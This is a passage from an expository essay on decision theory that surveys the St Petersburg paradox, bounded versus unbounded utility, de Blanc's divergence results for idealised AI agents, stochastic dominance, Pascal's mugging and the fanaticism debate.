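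Bernoulli treated the prizes as money and assumed that each doubling of a person's money adds the same amount of utility. The gamble is then worth only a few coins to someone who starts with one coin. But the problem returns if the prizes are e^(2ⁿ) coins, because their logarithms are 2ⁿ. *Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox* (2019) credits Karl Menger with first seeing, in 1934, that only a bounded utility function avoids the paradox. It also restates Kenneth Arrow's 1970 theorem that any utility function meeting the conditions of expected utility theory must have both an upper and a lower limit. Arrow's conditions cover prospects with infinitely many outcomes, which the basic von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem leaves out.

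Smaller probabilities do not keep expected utility finite if the prizes can grow to match. *A Resolution of St. Petersburg Paradox* (2021) proves that for any infinite sequence of probabilities that never increases, some utility function makes the expected utility diverge.

An AI system could face this gamble without a coin toss. If an undiscounted agent earns 1 per step and its run lasts 2ⁿ steps with probability 1/2ⁿ, its expected score is infinite. Discounting would keep the expected score finite.

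### A gamble with no fair price

A single infinite value is too coarse to distinguish between some gambles that clearly differ. *Surreal Decisions* (2021) compares two coin flips that both give infinite utility on heads. On tails, one gives 10,000 and the other takes 10,000 away. Both have infinite expected utility, although the first is clearly better. Such gambles can have different values if utilities are measured in surreal numbers, which include many infinite quantities of different sizes.

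Russell and Isaacs (2020) argue in *Infinite Prospects* that no number system can give the St Petersburg game a value. They imagine an agent called Lin, who values money linearly and prefers any prospect that is sure to turn out at least as well as another and might turn out better. A version of the game that stops after n flips, and pays nothing if heads has not come up, is worth n dollars to her. The full game never pays less than this version and sometimes pays more, so it is worth more than n dollars, whatever n is. But every prize in the game is finite, so Lin would prefer to keep anything worth more than every finite sum than to play. Anything equal in value to the game would have to be worth more than every finite sum, and would therefore be worth more than the game, which is a contradiction.

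Lin can still rank the gamble against other things, so its lack of a price might seem to matter only to theorists who want to calculate with one.

### A proof without utility numbers

In 2022 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published a proof that the trouble lies in the preferences themselves. It starts with an agent's preferences between prospects and does not assume that they come from a utility function, or even that they are complete or transitive. It shows that three conditions conflict:

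1. The agent never prefers A to B and also B to A.
2. There are outcomes X₁, X₂, X₄, X₈, … that are each more than twice as good as the last, measured from a baseline X₀. That is, an even chance of X₀ or X₂ is better than X₁ for sure, an even chance of X₀ or X₄ is better than X₂ for sure, and so on. An even chance of X₀ or X₁ is also better than X₀.
3. If one replaces every part of a mixture with something better, the whole mixture gets better, even if it has infinitely many parts (dominance).

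The mixture ½X₀ + ¼X₁ + ⅛X₂ + … gives X₀ with probability 1/2, X₁ with probability 1/4, X₂ with probability 1/8 and so on. The table shows each outcome replaced with a better gamble. The numbers in brackets are example utilities, and the proof does not depend on them.

| Probability | Original outcome | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | X₀ (0) | even chance of X₀ or X₁ (0.5) |
| 1/4 | X₁ (1) | even chance of X₀ or X₂ (1.5) |
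| 1/8 | X₂ (3) | even chance of X₀ or X₄ (4.5) |
| 1/16 | X₄ (9) | even chance of X₀ or X₈ (13.5) |
| … | … | … |

By condition 2, every replacement is an improvement, so by dominance the new mixture is better than the old one. In the new mixture, X₀ has half the probability of every row, for a total of 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2. X₁ appears only in the first row, with probability 1/4, X₂ only in the second, with probability 1/8, and so on. These are the original probabilities, so the two mixtures are the same and the agent prefers the mixture to itself, which violates condition 1.

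The rearrangement works only because the table has no last row. If overall utility had an upper limit, the outcomes could not keep doubling in value, so at some row there would be no suitable replacement.

An agent could keep condition 2 by refusing to compare prospects with infinite expectations, but it would then give up dominance. It would not count it as an improvement to add a unit of utility to every possible outcome, or to double the probability of every good one. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas use a very similar argument in their trilemma about tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs.

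If outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good, a much weaker form of dominance is enough for a contradiction. It requires only that a mixture be better than a fixed outcome if every part of the mixture is better than that outcome, and worse if every part is worse. Suppose a gamble pays 1, −3, 9, −27, 81, … with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32, …. Within each pair of neighbouring payoffs, the first is twice as likely as the second. The pair 1 and −3 therefore averages −1/3, the pair 9 and −27 averages −3, and every later pair also averages less than 0, so the gamble is worse than 0. But one can also leave the 1 on its own and pair −3 with 9, which averages 1, then −27 with 81, which averages 9, and so on. Every part is now better than 0, so the gamble is also better than 0.

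Christiano suggests that anyone committed to utilities with no upper or lower limit should give up ranking probability distributions and develop another way to choose under uncertainty. A designer would then have no objective to program until someone developed that alternative.

### The sure-thing principle with endless cases

Russell and Isaacs argue against limiting dominance to mixtures with finitely many parts. They use the sure-thing principle, which Leonard Savage made central to decision theory in 1954. Under this principle, if B is at least as good as A in each of several cases that cover every possibility, then B is at least as good overall, and if B is also better in one of them, it is better overall. The Countable Sure Thing Principle extends this to an infinite list of cases, each with a positive probability.

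Lin violates the extended principle. Suppose she has a St Petersburg ticket, A, and someone across town offers her $100 plus B, a ticket for a separate game with the same rules, in exchange for it. The ride costs $50, so swapping would leave her with B plus $50, and she sets off. At the door she learns that B has paid $16. A is still worth more to her than any finite sum, including the $116 she would now get for it, so she keeps A and goes home $50 poorer. She would have refused the swap whatever B had paid, so she would have done better to stay at home.

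Lin prefers A given any result for B, and prefers B given any result for A, so the extended principle implies that each ticket is better than the other. Now suppose she can swap her ticket for a one-in-a-million chance of a new one. Whatever her ticket pays, she will want to swap once she knows the amount, because even a one-in-a-million chance of a St Petersburg gamble has infinite expected value. The extended principle therefore also implies that she should prefer the swap before she looks, even though it gives her only a tiny chance of a ticket just like the one she already has.

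If Lin foresees her change of mind, she can refuse to make the trip, but a different offer still costs her money. Suppose a visitor will tell her what A has paid and then offer to swap it for B if she adds $100. She knows she will accept, and she now prefers A minus $50 to B minus $100. So she pays $50 to cancel the visit, although she could have let the visitor in and declined the swap.

Russell and Isaacs believe that anyone who rejects either the finite or the extended principle should reject the other, because some of the best arguments for both are the same. An agent that violates either can end up, merely because it learned something, with a plan that is worse than an available alternative whatever happens. It may give something up to avoid free information, or reject advice from a friend who has the same goals and knows more. These arguments apply however many things the agent might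 learn, and someone about to look out of a window has no finite list of everything they might see.

Some philosophers reply that an agent's choices at different times are like the moves of different players, each of whom can be rational even if the result is bad for all. This reply would excuse Lin, but also anyone who violates Savage's original principle. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne note that when there are infinitely many options, every option may be worse than some other option, so choosing a dominated one need not be a mistake. Lin's case is different because no option dominates staying at home.

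This case for treating the principles alike is strong but not conclusive. Russell and Isaacs acknowledge that some other arguments for Savage's principle, such as those about average results over many gambles, do not extend as easily. One could also exempt gambles that are worth more than any of their possible results. That would remove the contradiction, but Lin would still lose her $50.

The extended principle does not quite require a bounded numerical utility, because it allows one outcome to be infinitely better than another. Russell and Isaacs show that it does rule out any endless sequence of prospects that are each at least twice as good as the last, relative to some baseline. Their example of a permitted preference is Maggie, who compares prospects by the chance of a trip to the aquarium and considers the chance of a trip to the park only to break ties. In general, preferences satisfy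 the principle exactly when an ordered list of bounded utilities can represent them, with later utilities only breaking ties in earlier ones. A designer could rank safety above performance in this way, but then even the smallest gain in expected safety would outweigh any gain in performance.

Russell and Isaacs do not fully trust their conclusion. A person might prefer even a tiny chance of a longer life to a sure dollar, as long as the extra life is long enough. These preferences look reasonable, but they lead to the same problems as Lin's.

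### Agents that consider every computable hypothesis

An agent can face a St Petersburg gamble even if nobody offers it one, because its uncertainty about the world can have the same structure. Peter de Blanc proved in 2007 that this is unavoidable for a certain kind of idealised agent. The best-known example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent that gives some probability to every environment a computer could simulate.

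In de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, the environment is a function from whole-number inputs to whole-number outputs. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits the results. Some computable formula sets a minimum for each of these probabilities. If the agent's utility is a computable function of the output, the expected utility of an untried input converges if and only if that utility function is bounded.

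The proof relies on numbers that grow faster than any computer can calculate. Put all computer programs in a numbered list, and let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs, ignoring programs that never finish. Suppose some computable function F were greater than B everywhere. Then a program could find its own position p in the list and output F(p). B(p) would be at least F(p), which contradicts the assumption that F is greater than B everywhere, so no such F exists. It follows that B exceeds every computable function infinitely often, because if B exceeded one only finitely often, adding a large enough constant to that function would make it greater than B everywhere.

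Each program that outputs a number m has a matching hypothesis, under which the environment agrees with everything observed so far and the next output has a utility of at least m in size, whether positive or negative. The hypothesis is computable because a search through the possible outputs will eventually find one with a utility that large. Its probability therefore has a computable lower bound, which may shrink quickly along the list, but B grows faster than the bound shrinks. For infinitely many of these hypotheses, the utility is therefore at least 1/probability in size. Each of them contributes at least 1 in size to the expected utility sum, so the sum cannot converge.

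About 50 characters of code can describe a tower of a thousand 10s, that is, 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10 and so on. If the prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each bit of code, 50 characters reduce it to about 1 in 10¹²⁰. Multiplying a utility as large as the tower by that probability hardly reduces it. Steeper penalties don't help, because the theorem covers any penalty that a computer can calculate.

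De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extends the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly, and whose utility depends on its entire infinite sequence of perceptions. If, for every level of utility, some finite sequence of perceptions guarantees more than that level, then the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If, for every level, some finite sequence also guarantees less, then the expected utility of every policy is undefined. More evidence does not help, because observations never reduce the probability of a hypothesis that predicted them with certainty.

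De Blanc names four ways out:

- **The agent could care about something other than its perceptions.** The theorem would no longer apply, but de Blanc suspects that the argument extends to some objectives of this kind.
- **The utility function could be uncomputable.** One example is the length of the shortest program that generates the agent's perceptions. This has no upper limit but a finite expected value. A designer could not program it exactly.
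- **The agent could consider fewer hypotheses.** The designer would then have to decide which computable environments are impossible.
- **The utility function could be bounded.** De Blanc considers this perhaps the simplest approach, because it guarantees convergence.

Some agents' utility functions are automatically bounded. De Blanc calls a utility function computable if seeing more of a sequence of perceptions determines the utility of the whole sequence ever more precisely. If only finitely many perceptions are possible at each step, every such function is bounded. Wyeth and Hutter guarantee an optimal policy by assuming that utility is continuous, which also implies a bound when there are finitely many actions and observations. But de Blanc's 2009 theorem also covers objectives that are not computable in this sense. For example, an agent's utility might be the number of steps until a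 stop signal, or 0 if the signal never comes. This objective needs only two possible perceptions, yet every policy has an infinite or undefined expected utility.

Present-day AI systems do not weigh every computable hypothesis, so the theorems do not prove that their expected utilities diverge. But the theorems do show that an objective with no upper limit becomes harder to use as an agent considers a wider range of hypotheses.

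### Excluding the troublesome gambles

A common reply is that unlimited utility is harmless if extreme outcomes are improbable enough. If an agent considers only gambles with finite expected utility, none of the proofs above apply. *Utility need not be bounded* defends a version of this approach, revising Savage's axioms to allow unbounded utilities and the better-behaved infinite games.

Mixing two gambles from this set gives another gamble with a finite expectation. If the agent's expected utility is finite to begin with, counting good and bad outcomes separately, it remains finite after any observation that had a positive probability. Strangely, this also means that no such observation could convince the agent that it faces a real St Petersburg gamble.

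An unbounded objective also gives finite expectations only if the agent is certain that it does not face a St Petersburg gamble. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of such a gamble has infinite expected value. Wilkinson argues that our evidence supports a distribution of this form over the value of the future, so the problem is more than a technicality. "Leverage penalties" are meant to keep the expectation finite by lowering the probability of hypotheses in proportion to how much they let the agent affect, but the designer then has to justify these lower probabilities as well as the objective.

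A stricter rule allows only gambles with finitely many possible outcomes. The original von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem then applies, and utility needs no upper limit. One argument for this rule comes from physics. If a finite region of space and time can hold only a finite amount of information, the part of the universe that an agent can affect may have only finitely many possible futures. But in that case one future is the best, so utility has an upper limit anyway.

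The rule differs from a bound only if there are infinitely many possible outcomes and each gamble includes finitely many of them. The agent's choices can then depend on where its list of outcomes stops, and an agent that can always think of one more possibility has no natural place to stop. If it considers 99 flips of the St Petersburg coin, the gamble is worth 99 and it prefers a sure 100. If it considers 101, it prefers the gamble, even though the extra two flips matter in fewer than one game in 10²⁹.

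### Ranking by stochastic dominance

An agent could also stop calculating expectations. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) proposes that a rational agent need only avoid options that another option stochastically dominates. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each payoff level and more likely to reach at least one. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails stochastically dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads. The first ticket pays less if the coin lands heads, but both give an even chance of at least $1 and only the first can pay $2.

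This rule handles the St Petersburg gamble well. The agent may take either the gamble or a sure 100, because neither dominates the other. But the agent must prefer a version of the gamble with 1 added to every prize, although both versions have infinite expected value. The Pasadena game has payoffs of 2, −2, 8/3, −4, … with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, and its expected value depends on the order in which one adds the terms. The agent must still prefer a version with 1 added to every payoff. Christiano's proof does not apply, because an even chance of X₀ or X₂ does not dominate a guaranteed X₁, however good X₂ is.

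On its own, the rule is too permissive because it allows an agent to choose a 51 percent chance of saving 10 lives over a 50 percent chance of saving 1,000. Tarsney answers that the agent should consider the total value of the world, most of which it neither controls nor knows. This background uncertainty can make one option dominate another.

A gamble saves two lives or loses one, with equal probability. The background is the value of everything the gamble doesn't affect. For any level of total value, if the background is up to 2 below that level, the gamble has a 50% chance of raising the total to at least that level. If the background is at the level or less than 1 above it, the gamble has a 50% chance of dropping the total below it. The first range is twice as wide as the second. So if the probability density of the background never changes by more than a factor of 2 over a distance of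 3, the gamble raises the chance of reaching each level and therefore dominates doing nothing.

Tarsney proves that an option with a higher expected value will dominate its rival if there is enough background uncertainty of the right kind. The tails of the background distribution must shrink no faster than exponentially, which rules out a normal distribution. The table shows how large the chance of success must be for a gamble that also has a 50 percent chance of losing one life. It uses two background distributions, Laplace and Cauchy, which each put 95 percent of the probability between −500 and 500 lives. The Laplace distribution has exponential tails, and the Cauchy distribution has much heavier ones.

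| Lives saved if it succeeds | Chance needed for a positive expected value | Chance needed to dominate, Laplace | Chance needed to dominate, Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.2523 | 0.2597 |
| 2,000 | 0.00025 | 0.0030 | 0.0095 |

Stochastic dominance requires almost the same choices as expected value for the ordinary gamble, but it lets the agent decline the long shot until the chance of success is at least 12 times as high. Below some threshold probability, no prize makes a long shot dominate a sure gain. This threshold is roughly 1 divided by the width of the background uncertainty, or about one in a billion if that width is a billion lives.

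Tarsney argues that our background uncertainty is at least this wide because nobody knows how large the universe is. One prior from cosmology gives a finite universe of volume V a probability density proportional to V^(−5/3). This prior makes the expected volume infinite, so the uncertainty that makes stochastic dominance informative can also leave expected total value undefined.

Luc Lauwers and Peter Vallentyne object that stochastic dominance leads to odd results when one averages gambles. Two St Petersburg tickets can be arranged so that whenever one pays the minimum of 2, the other pays more. Their average pays 3, 5, 9, … with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which is the original gamble with 1 added to every prize. By stochastic dominance, the average of two equally good tickets is therefore better than either. Tarsney accepts this as a fact about infinite expectations, which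 is reasonable, since the average offers larger prizes with the same probabilities.

Lin's trip across town is harder for the rule to handle. Before she leaves, B plus $50 dominates A, so she has to prefer the plan to swap. After she learns that B has paid $16, neither swapping nor keeping A dominates the other. So the rule no longer requires her to go home $50 poorer, but it still permits it. To avoid the loss reliably, she needs another rule that makes her stick to her plan.

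The approach also gives less guidance to an agent with a narrow objective. If a system's objective covers only the result of its own task, uncertainty about distant galaxies doesn't affect its payoff. Tarsney points out that any doubt about the correct distribution can still produce heavy tails, but these are not enough if the background uncertainty is narrow compared with the stakes. Most options then remain permissible, and the designer still has to decide how much risk the agent should take.

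## Pascal's mugging and the dispute over tiny probabilities

An agent with unbounded utility can make strange choices even when there are only two possible outcomes and both are finite, so it is not enough to exclude gambles with infinitely many possible prizes, such as the St Petersburg gamble. The standard example is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger gets an agent to hand over its money by promising an absurdly large reward. The name comes from Blaise Pascal's argument that any chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes belief in God a good bet, although the mugger promises only a finite reward.

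### The mugger's arithmetic

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who tries to get a fictional Pascal to hand over his wallet. Pascal maximises expected utility and values every extra happy day equally, without limit. The contents of his wallet are worth one happy day to him. The mugger claims to have magical powers, and Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has them and will keep any promise at one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days for the wallet. The offer has an expected value of 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 happy days, more than the wallet is worth to Pascal, so he hands it over.

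When Pascal says he doubts the mathematics of infinity, the mugger answers that his powers are "strictly finite". The expected-utility calculation multiplies one probability by one payoff, and both are finite. A ceiling on utility would let Pascal keep his wallet only if the ceiling were below about 10¹⁶ days.

The mugger wins because of the order in which the questions are asked. Pascal first refuses an offer to repay him 2,000 times over, because he finds a large promise less believable than a small one. Later he gives a single probability that the mugger will keep any promise, however generous, before he has heard it. The mugger can then win by naming any number above 10¹⁶. The philosopher Peter Baumann replied that the probability should fall faster than the promised reward rises, as Kosonen (2022) notes in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*.

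For an AI that follows a formal version of Occam's razor, the probability does not fall that fast. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined the name, made this point in the original *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), in which a mugger demands five dollars and threatens to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. Each added arrow stands for repeating the previous operation, so 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 7.6 trillion 3s, each an exponent of the one below. The number with four arrows is far larger. As with the tower of a thousand 10s, halving the probability for each bit of description does almost nothing to offset its size. Unlike a person, an AI that simply applies its formula would not dismiss the threat.

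In a follow-up, *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky points out that Bostrom's numbers are too small to cause this problem. About 60 bits of complexity are enough to bring a hypothesis's probability below 10⁻¹⁸, and a world with interdimensional magicians could easily need that many. More than 332 bits would offset even a promise to save 10¹⁰⁰ lives. But offsetting a promise to save a googolplex of lives (10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰) would take about 10¹⁰⁰ bits, and no short description of a magician is that complex.

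Yudkowsky also objects to using the name for every argument with high stakes, because the puzzle depends on a tiny probability. Wearing a seatbelt, or spending money to lower a one-in-ten risk of disaster, is not an example of it. Balfour (2021), in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, tries to extend the puzzle to ordinary choices by replacing the magic with plausible facts about the long-term future. An everyday choice has some minuscule chance of affecting the fate of humanity, and a large enough future could make that chance outweigh everything else about the choice.

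### Fifty thousand good trades

One response is to reject unbounded utility. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that the alternatives to unbounded utility are also hard to accept. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers a series of swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability of getting them by 0.999. The first swap gives ten years with probability 0.999, and the second gives 100 years with probability 0.999².

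| Swaps | Years of life if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | just under 1/2 |
| 13,808 | 10¹³⁸⁰⁸ | just over one in a million |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 2 in 10²² |

Every swap looks like a good deal, but a person who accepts all of them gives up a sure year of life and almost certainly dies that night. Beckstead and Thomas turn this into a trilemma. Any way of ranking prospects must have at least one of these features:

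- **Fanaticism**, which they call recklessness. For any finite payoff x and any positive probability p, there is a finite payoff y such that a chance p of y is better than x for sure.
- **Timidity.** However strictly one defines a "slight" drop in probability, there is some payoff and some slight drop in its probability that no finite increase in the payoff can make up for.
- **Non-transitivity.** Some A is better than B, and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

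The proof assumes that the ranking is not timid, so on some definition of "slight", a larger payoff can always make up for a slight drop in probability. One can therefore start with x for sure and lower the probability to p in finitely many slight steps, raising the payoff enough each time to make the step an improvement. If the ranking is also transitive, the final prospect is better than x for sure, as fanaticism requires.

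This proof does not assume that the agent maximises expected utility. For agents that do, Beckstead and Thomas show that fanaticism is equivalent to having no upper limit on utility. Ordinary caution does not prevent fanaticism. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, an agent may multiply a prize's utility by a function of its probability, such as the square, instead of the probability itself. Squaring makes a one-in-a-million chance count as one in a trillion, but the agent still prefers that chance to a certain prize if the uncertain prize is more than a trillion times as good.

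Few designers would choose non-transitive preferences. An agent that preferred each ticket to the one before it, and the first ticket to the last, would pay a small fee to swap the last ticket for the first and then begin swapping again.

A fanatical agent prefers a tiny chance of a long enough finite life to a hundred sure years, so it should also prefer the same chance of an infinite life, which is even better. It would therefore give up any finite good for any positive chance of an infinite one, unless the infinite one were proved impossible. Beckstead and Thomas also argue that uncertainty about values can make an agent fanatical. Suppose an agent is 99 percent sure that utility is bounded and 1 percent sure that it is not, and averages the two theories by their probabilities. The average has no upper limit, so the agent is fanatical.

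One traditional defence of maximising expected utility is that it does best in the long run, because the average result over many gambles comes close to the expected one. Kosonen shows that this defence fails when the probabilities are small enough. In her example, Satan offers every fifty years to flip a biased coin for the whole of humanity. Heads brings utopia on a vast number of planets, and tails brings fifty years of torture. He makes the offer 20 million times, but the coin is so biased that the chance of even one head is less than one in a googolplex. An expected-utility maximiser accepts every time, which almost certainly leads to a billion years of torture. The better arguments for fanaticism do not rely on long-run results.

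### An argument from distant lives

Beckstead and Thomas proposed one of these arguments, which uses the idea that distant events we cannot affect should not change which of our options is better. Kosonen gives a version that uses stochastic dominance.

Suppose a safe option creates one happy life for sure, and a risky one creates four happy lives with a chance of 0.28. On a distant planet, the number of happy lives depends on the same lottery:

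| Probability | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risky option | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distant planet | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Safe option plus planet | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Risky option plus planet | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The total ranges from 1 to 4 under both options, but the 0.28 probability is on the lowest total under the safe option and on the highest under the risky one. The risky option is therefore more likely to reach at least 2, at least 3 and 4, so it stochastically dominates the safe one. If the planet should make no difference to which option is better, the risky option is also better without the planet.

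The same construction works for a one-in-a-million chance. The planet then has up to a million lives, and the risky option needs to create only 1,000,001 lives. Scaling up the sure payoff as well extends the argument to full fanaticism.

Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, identifies three premises here. The first is stochastic dominance. The second, simple separability, is that adding the same distant prospect to two options does not change their order, as long as every prospect has finitely many outcomes. The third, compensation, is that enough extra value in one place can always make up for a loss in another. All three sound plausible, but Russell argues that the reasons for simple separability also support it without the restriction to finitely many outcomes. If the distant prospect is irrelevant because we cannot affect it, it should be irrelevant however many outcomes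 it has. But without the restriction, the three premises contradict one another.

Lauwers and Vallentyne's two linked St Petersburg tickets show why. The average of the two tickets is the same gamble with 1 added to every prize, so it dominates each ticket. If the prizes are happy lives, unrestricted separability implies that creating the average number both here and far away is better than using one ticket here and the other far away, even though both arrangements always create the same total number of lives.

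A defender of fanaticism can consistently keep the restricted premise and treat infinite lotteries as a special case, but they must then explain why the number of outcomes on a distant planet matters when the planet itself does not. Another option is to reject compensation, for example by holding that a galaxy might become "saturated", so that further lives there add almost no value. In Russell's model of this view, the values of the near and far parts of the world each have a limit, so the view satisfies unrestricted separability but is not fanatical.

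### Wilkinson's argument from ancient history

In *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022), Wilkinson offers three arguments, of which the last is meant to be the most compelling. Russell reconstructs it from two further premises besides stochastic dominance and compensation:

- **Background independence.** Adding the same known outcome far away to two options does not change their order.
- **Negative reflection.** If A would be no better than B whatever you learned about some question, then A is no better than B now.

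Suppose fanaticism is false, so that some long shot with an enormous prize is no better than a safe option. Tarsney showed that enough background uncertainty can make such a long shot stochastically dominate the safe option. Wilkinson takes the background to be how well people's lives went in the ancient Indus Valley, about which archaeologists still know little. Given this uncertainty, the long shot is better. But if researchers found out exactly what happened there, the background would be known, and by background independence the long shot would be no better than the safe option, whatever they found. By negative reflection, the long shot is therefore no better now, which is a contradiction. Wilkinson concludes that we should accept fanaticism rather than let our choice depend on research when its findings would make no difference.

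Russell replies that negative reflection and stochastic dominance together rule out fanaticism. A fanatical agent must value some lottery above every prize it can pay, as Lin valued her St Petersburg ticket. If two lotteries of this kind are independent and the second has slightly larger prizes, the second stochastically dominates the first, so it is better. But no prize the second can pay is better than a ticket for the first, so by negative reflection the second is not better. Wilkinson's premises therefore cannot all be true, and the one that made the Indus Valley case so persuasive also counts against his conclusion.

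Negative reflection also causes trouble for incomplete rankings. Russell's example uses a hike and a show, neither of which is better than the other and which are not equally good, but the streams C (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, …) and D (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, …) also work. The overtaking criterion does not rank them, even if C gets an extra 0.5 in its first period. Suppose one gamble gives this improved C on heads and D on tails, and another gives D on heads and the original C on tails. The first gamble is better, because it has the same probabilities and one improved prize. But the agent cannot rank the two gambles' results on either heads or tails, so negative reflection implies that the first gamble is not better. An agent that follows the overtaking criterion therefore has to give up either negative reflection or the rule that only outcomes and their probabilities matter.

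One could keep only a weaker form of reflection, such as the sure-thing principle, that covers questions with finitely many answers. The Indus Valley argument then fails, because its background has infinitely many possible values. But Russell proves that this weaker principle still leads to fanaticism about gains or about losses when combined with background independence, stochastic dominance, compensation and a modest assumption about which gambles are comparable.

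The function −2⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of happy lives, limits gains but may not limit losses. It never rises above 0, so an agent that maximises its expected value is not fanatical about gains. Adding ten distant lives divides every expected utility by 1,024 and leaves the ranking unchanged, as background independence requires. But if n can be negative, to represent lives of misery, the function has no lower limit. The agent would then accept one miserable life for certain to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of 20 such lives. The capped function 1 − e^(−S/100) has the same shape, so it is also unbounded below if totals can be negative.

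Russell endorses neither side and thinks it premature to be confident in any of the consistent views. Still, the results weaken one common reason for accepting fanaticism, that it seems to follow from simple and general principles. Given Russell's other assumptions, separability and reflection both favour bounded utility in their general form and support fanaticism only when restricted.

### Lowering the probability of great influence

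A designer who wants to keep utility unbounded could instead change the agent's probabilities. Yudkowsky credits the economist Robin Hanson with the most developed proposal, the leverage penalty. In a world of N people, only a few can each decide the fate of all N. Before seeing any evidence, an agent should therefore assign a probability of at most about 1/N to being one of them.

For each hypothesis, the agent would have to estimate its complexity and the number of people whose fate depends on the agent's decision. A hypothesis that takes K bits to describe and puts N lives at stake gets a weight of roughly 2⁻ᴷ/N. Multiplying by N lives leaves 2⁻ᴷ, so the size of the mugger's promise cancels out. These contributions also have a finite sum across all hypotheses. De Blanc's theorem does not apply to this penalty, because the theorem assumes a computable lower bound on every hypothesis's probability.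 Dividing by N breaks that assumption, since N can grow faster than any computable function.

The penalty has a more principled basis than the wish to avoid paying the mugger, but Yudkowsky shows that it can make an agent impossible to convince that five dollars will save a googolplex of people. If the mugger tore open the sky as proof, the agent could come to believe in the mugger's powers, but overcoming a prior of one in a googolplex takes about 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence, more than anyone can receive in a lifetime. It would always be more likely that the agent's neurons had rearranged themselves by chance to produce the vision than that the claim was true.

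The same prior can distort science. If a simple theory of dark energy fits all the data but implies that our descendants could number a googolplex, an agent with this prior must reject the theory because it would give people alive today too much influence. Ordinary physics does not cause this problem. Yudkowsky roughly estimates that the reachable universe could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, so the prior probability that the humans who have lived so far are responsible for it is about 10⁻⁶⁸. About 226 bits of evidence can overcome that prior, and the eyes deliver far more than that every second.

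Kosonen points out that the mugger can avoid the leverage penalty by promising to extend the victim's own life. Hanson justified the penalty on the grounds that it would be surprising for one person to control the fate of a googolplex of others, but people ordinarily have control over their own future. An agent whose utility grows with its own running time could face the same offer, and the penalty would then give little protection.

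Other defenders make the penalty depend directly on utility, regardless of who benefits. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* calls this the most promising way to justify refusing the mugger, but concedes that it still permits some long shots and that evidence may overturn the prior. If evidence can overturn the penalty, a mugger with a more convincing story may still succeed, but if it cannot, the agent has let its values settle a question of fact in advance.

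### Muggers on both sides

*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues Bostrom's dialogue to develop the idea that the agent's probabilities may be fine and it has only forgotten to consider what might happen if it refuses. Pascal first tries to protect himself with a formula in which the chance of receiving x happy days falls roughly in proportion to 1/x. The mugger then introduces a boss who has 2ˣ colleagues making the same promise, and the expected value becomes infinite again. Pascal could switch to a formula that falls exponentially, but then he would be choosing his probabilities to get the answer he wants. Refusing to give any probability would be just as arbitrary.

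A stranger then offers a reply modelled on the "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager. Another magician might give Pascal the same 10¹⁸ days for keeping his wallet. This possibility is as remote as the one the mugger described and supports the opposite choice, so the two cancel out. The mugger's request also makes his story less believable, because a being with unlimited powers would hardly need ten livres.

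Hiller and Hasan's rule requires an agent to match the remote outcomes of one option with remote outcomes of the other that have the same probability and value. Matched outcomes cancel, but the rule does not ignore an outcome just because it is improbable. The mugger is very unlikely to attack at any given moment, but stepping back makes an attack less likely at every moment, so nothing cancels. The slight risk that a car journey worsens climate change does not cancel out either.

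With Bostrom's numbers, maximising expected value favours refusing only if the chance of a reward for paying exceeds the chance of the same reward for refusing by no more than about 10⁻¹⁸. Both chances are around 10⁻¹⁶, so they must agree to within 1 percent. If the mugger promises a thousand times as much, they must agree to within 0.001 percent. Yudkowsky anticipated this problem in 2007, arguing that unless the probabilities cancel exactly, even a tiny difference will determine what the AI does. Hiller and Hasan answer that Pascal has no reason to think the reward more likely for paying than for refusing, or the reverse. But this is a claim about what Pascal knows, and a powerful AI would keep looking for such reasons. The stranger in their paper admits that if the two chances were not equal, perhaps Pascal should take the offer.

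Even if refusing had the higher expected value, the agent would refuse because of imaginary magicians rather than because it values its wallet. If the agent considers infinitely many remote outcomes, cancelling them in pairs may also give no definite answer. For example, a gamble that pays 1, −3, 9, −27, … is better or worse than 0 depending on which payoffs the agent pairs.

### Ignoring small probabilities

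The simplest reply to the mugger is to treat a probability of one in 10 quadrillion as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested something similar about the St Petersburg gamble in 1714, and Bradley Monton defended the view in 2019 under the name "Nicolausian discounting". The agent picks a threshold, treats any smaller probability as zero and then maximises expected utility as usual.

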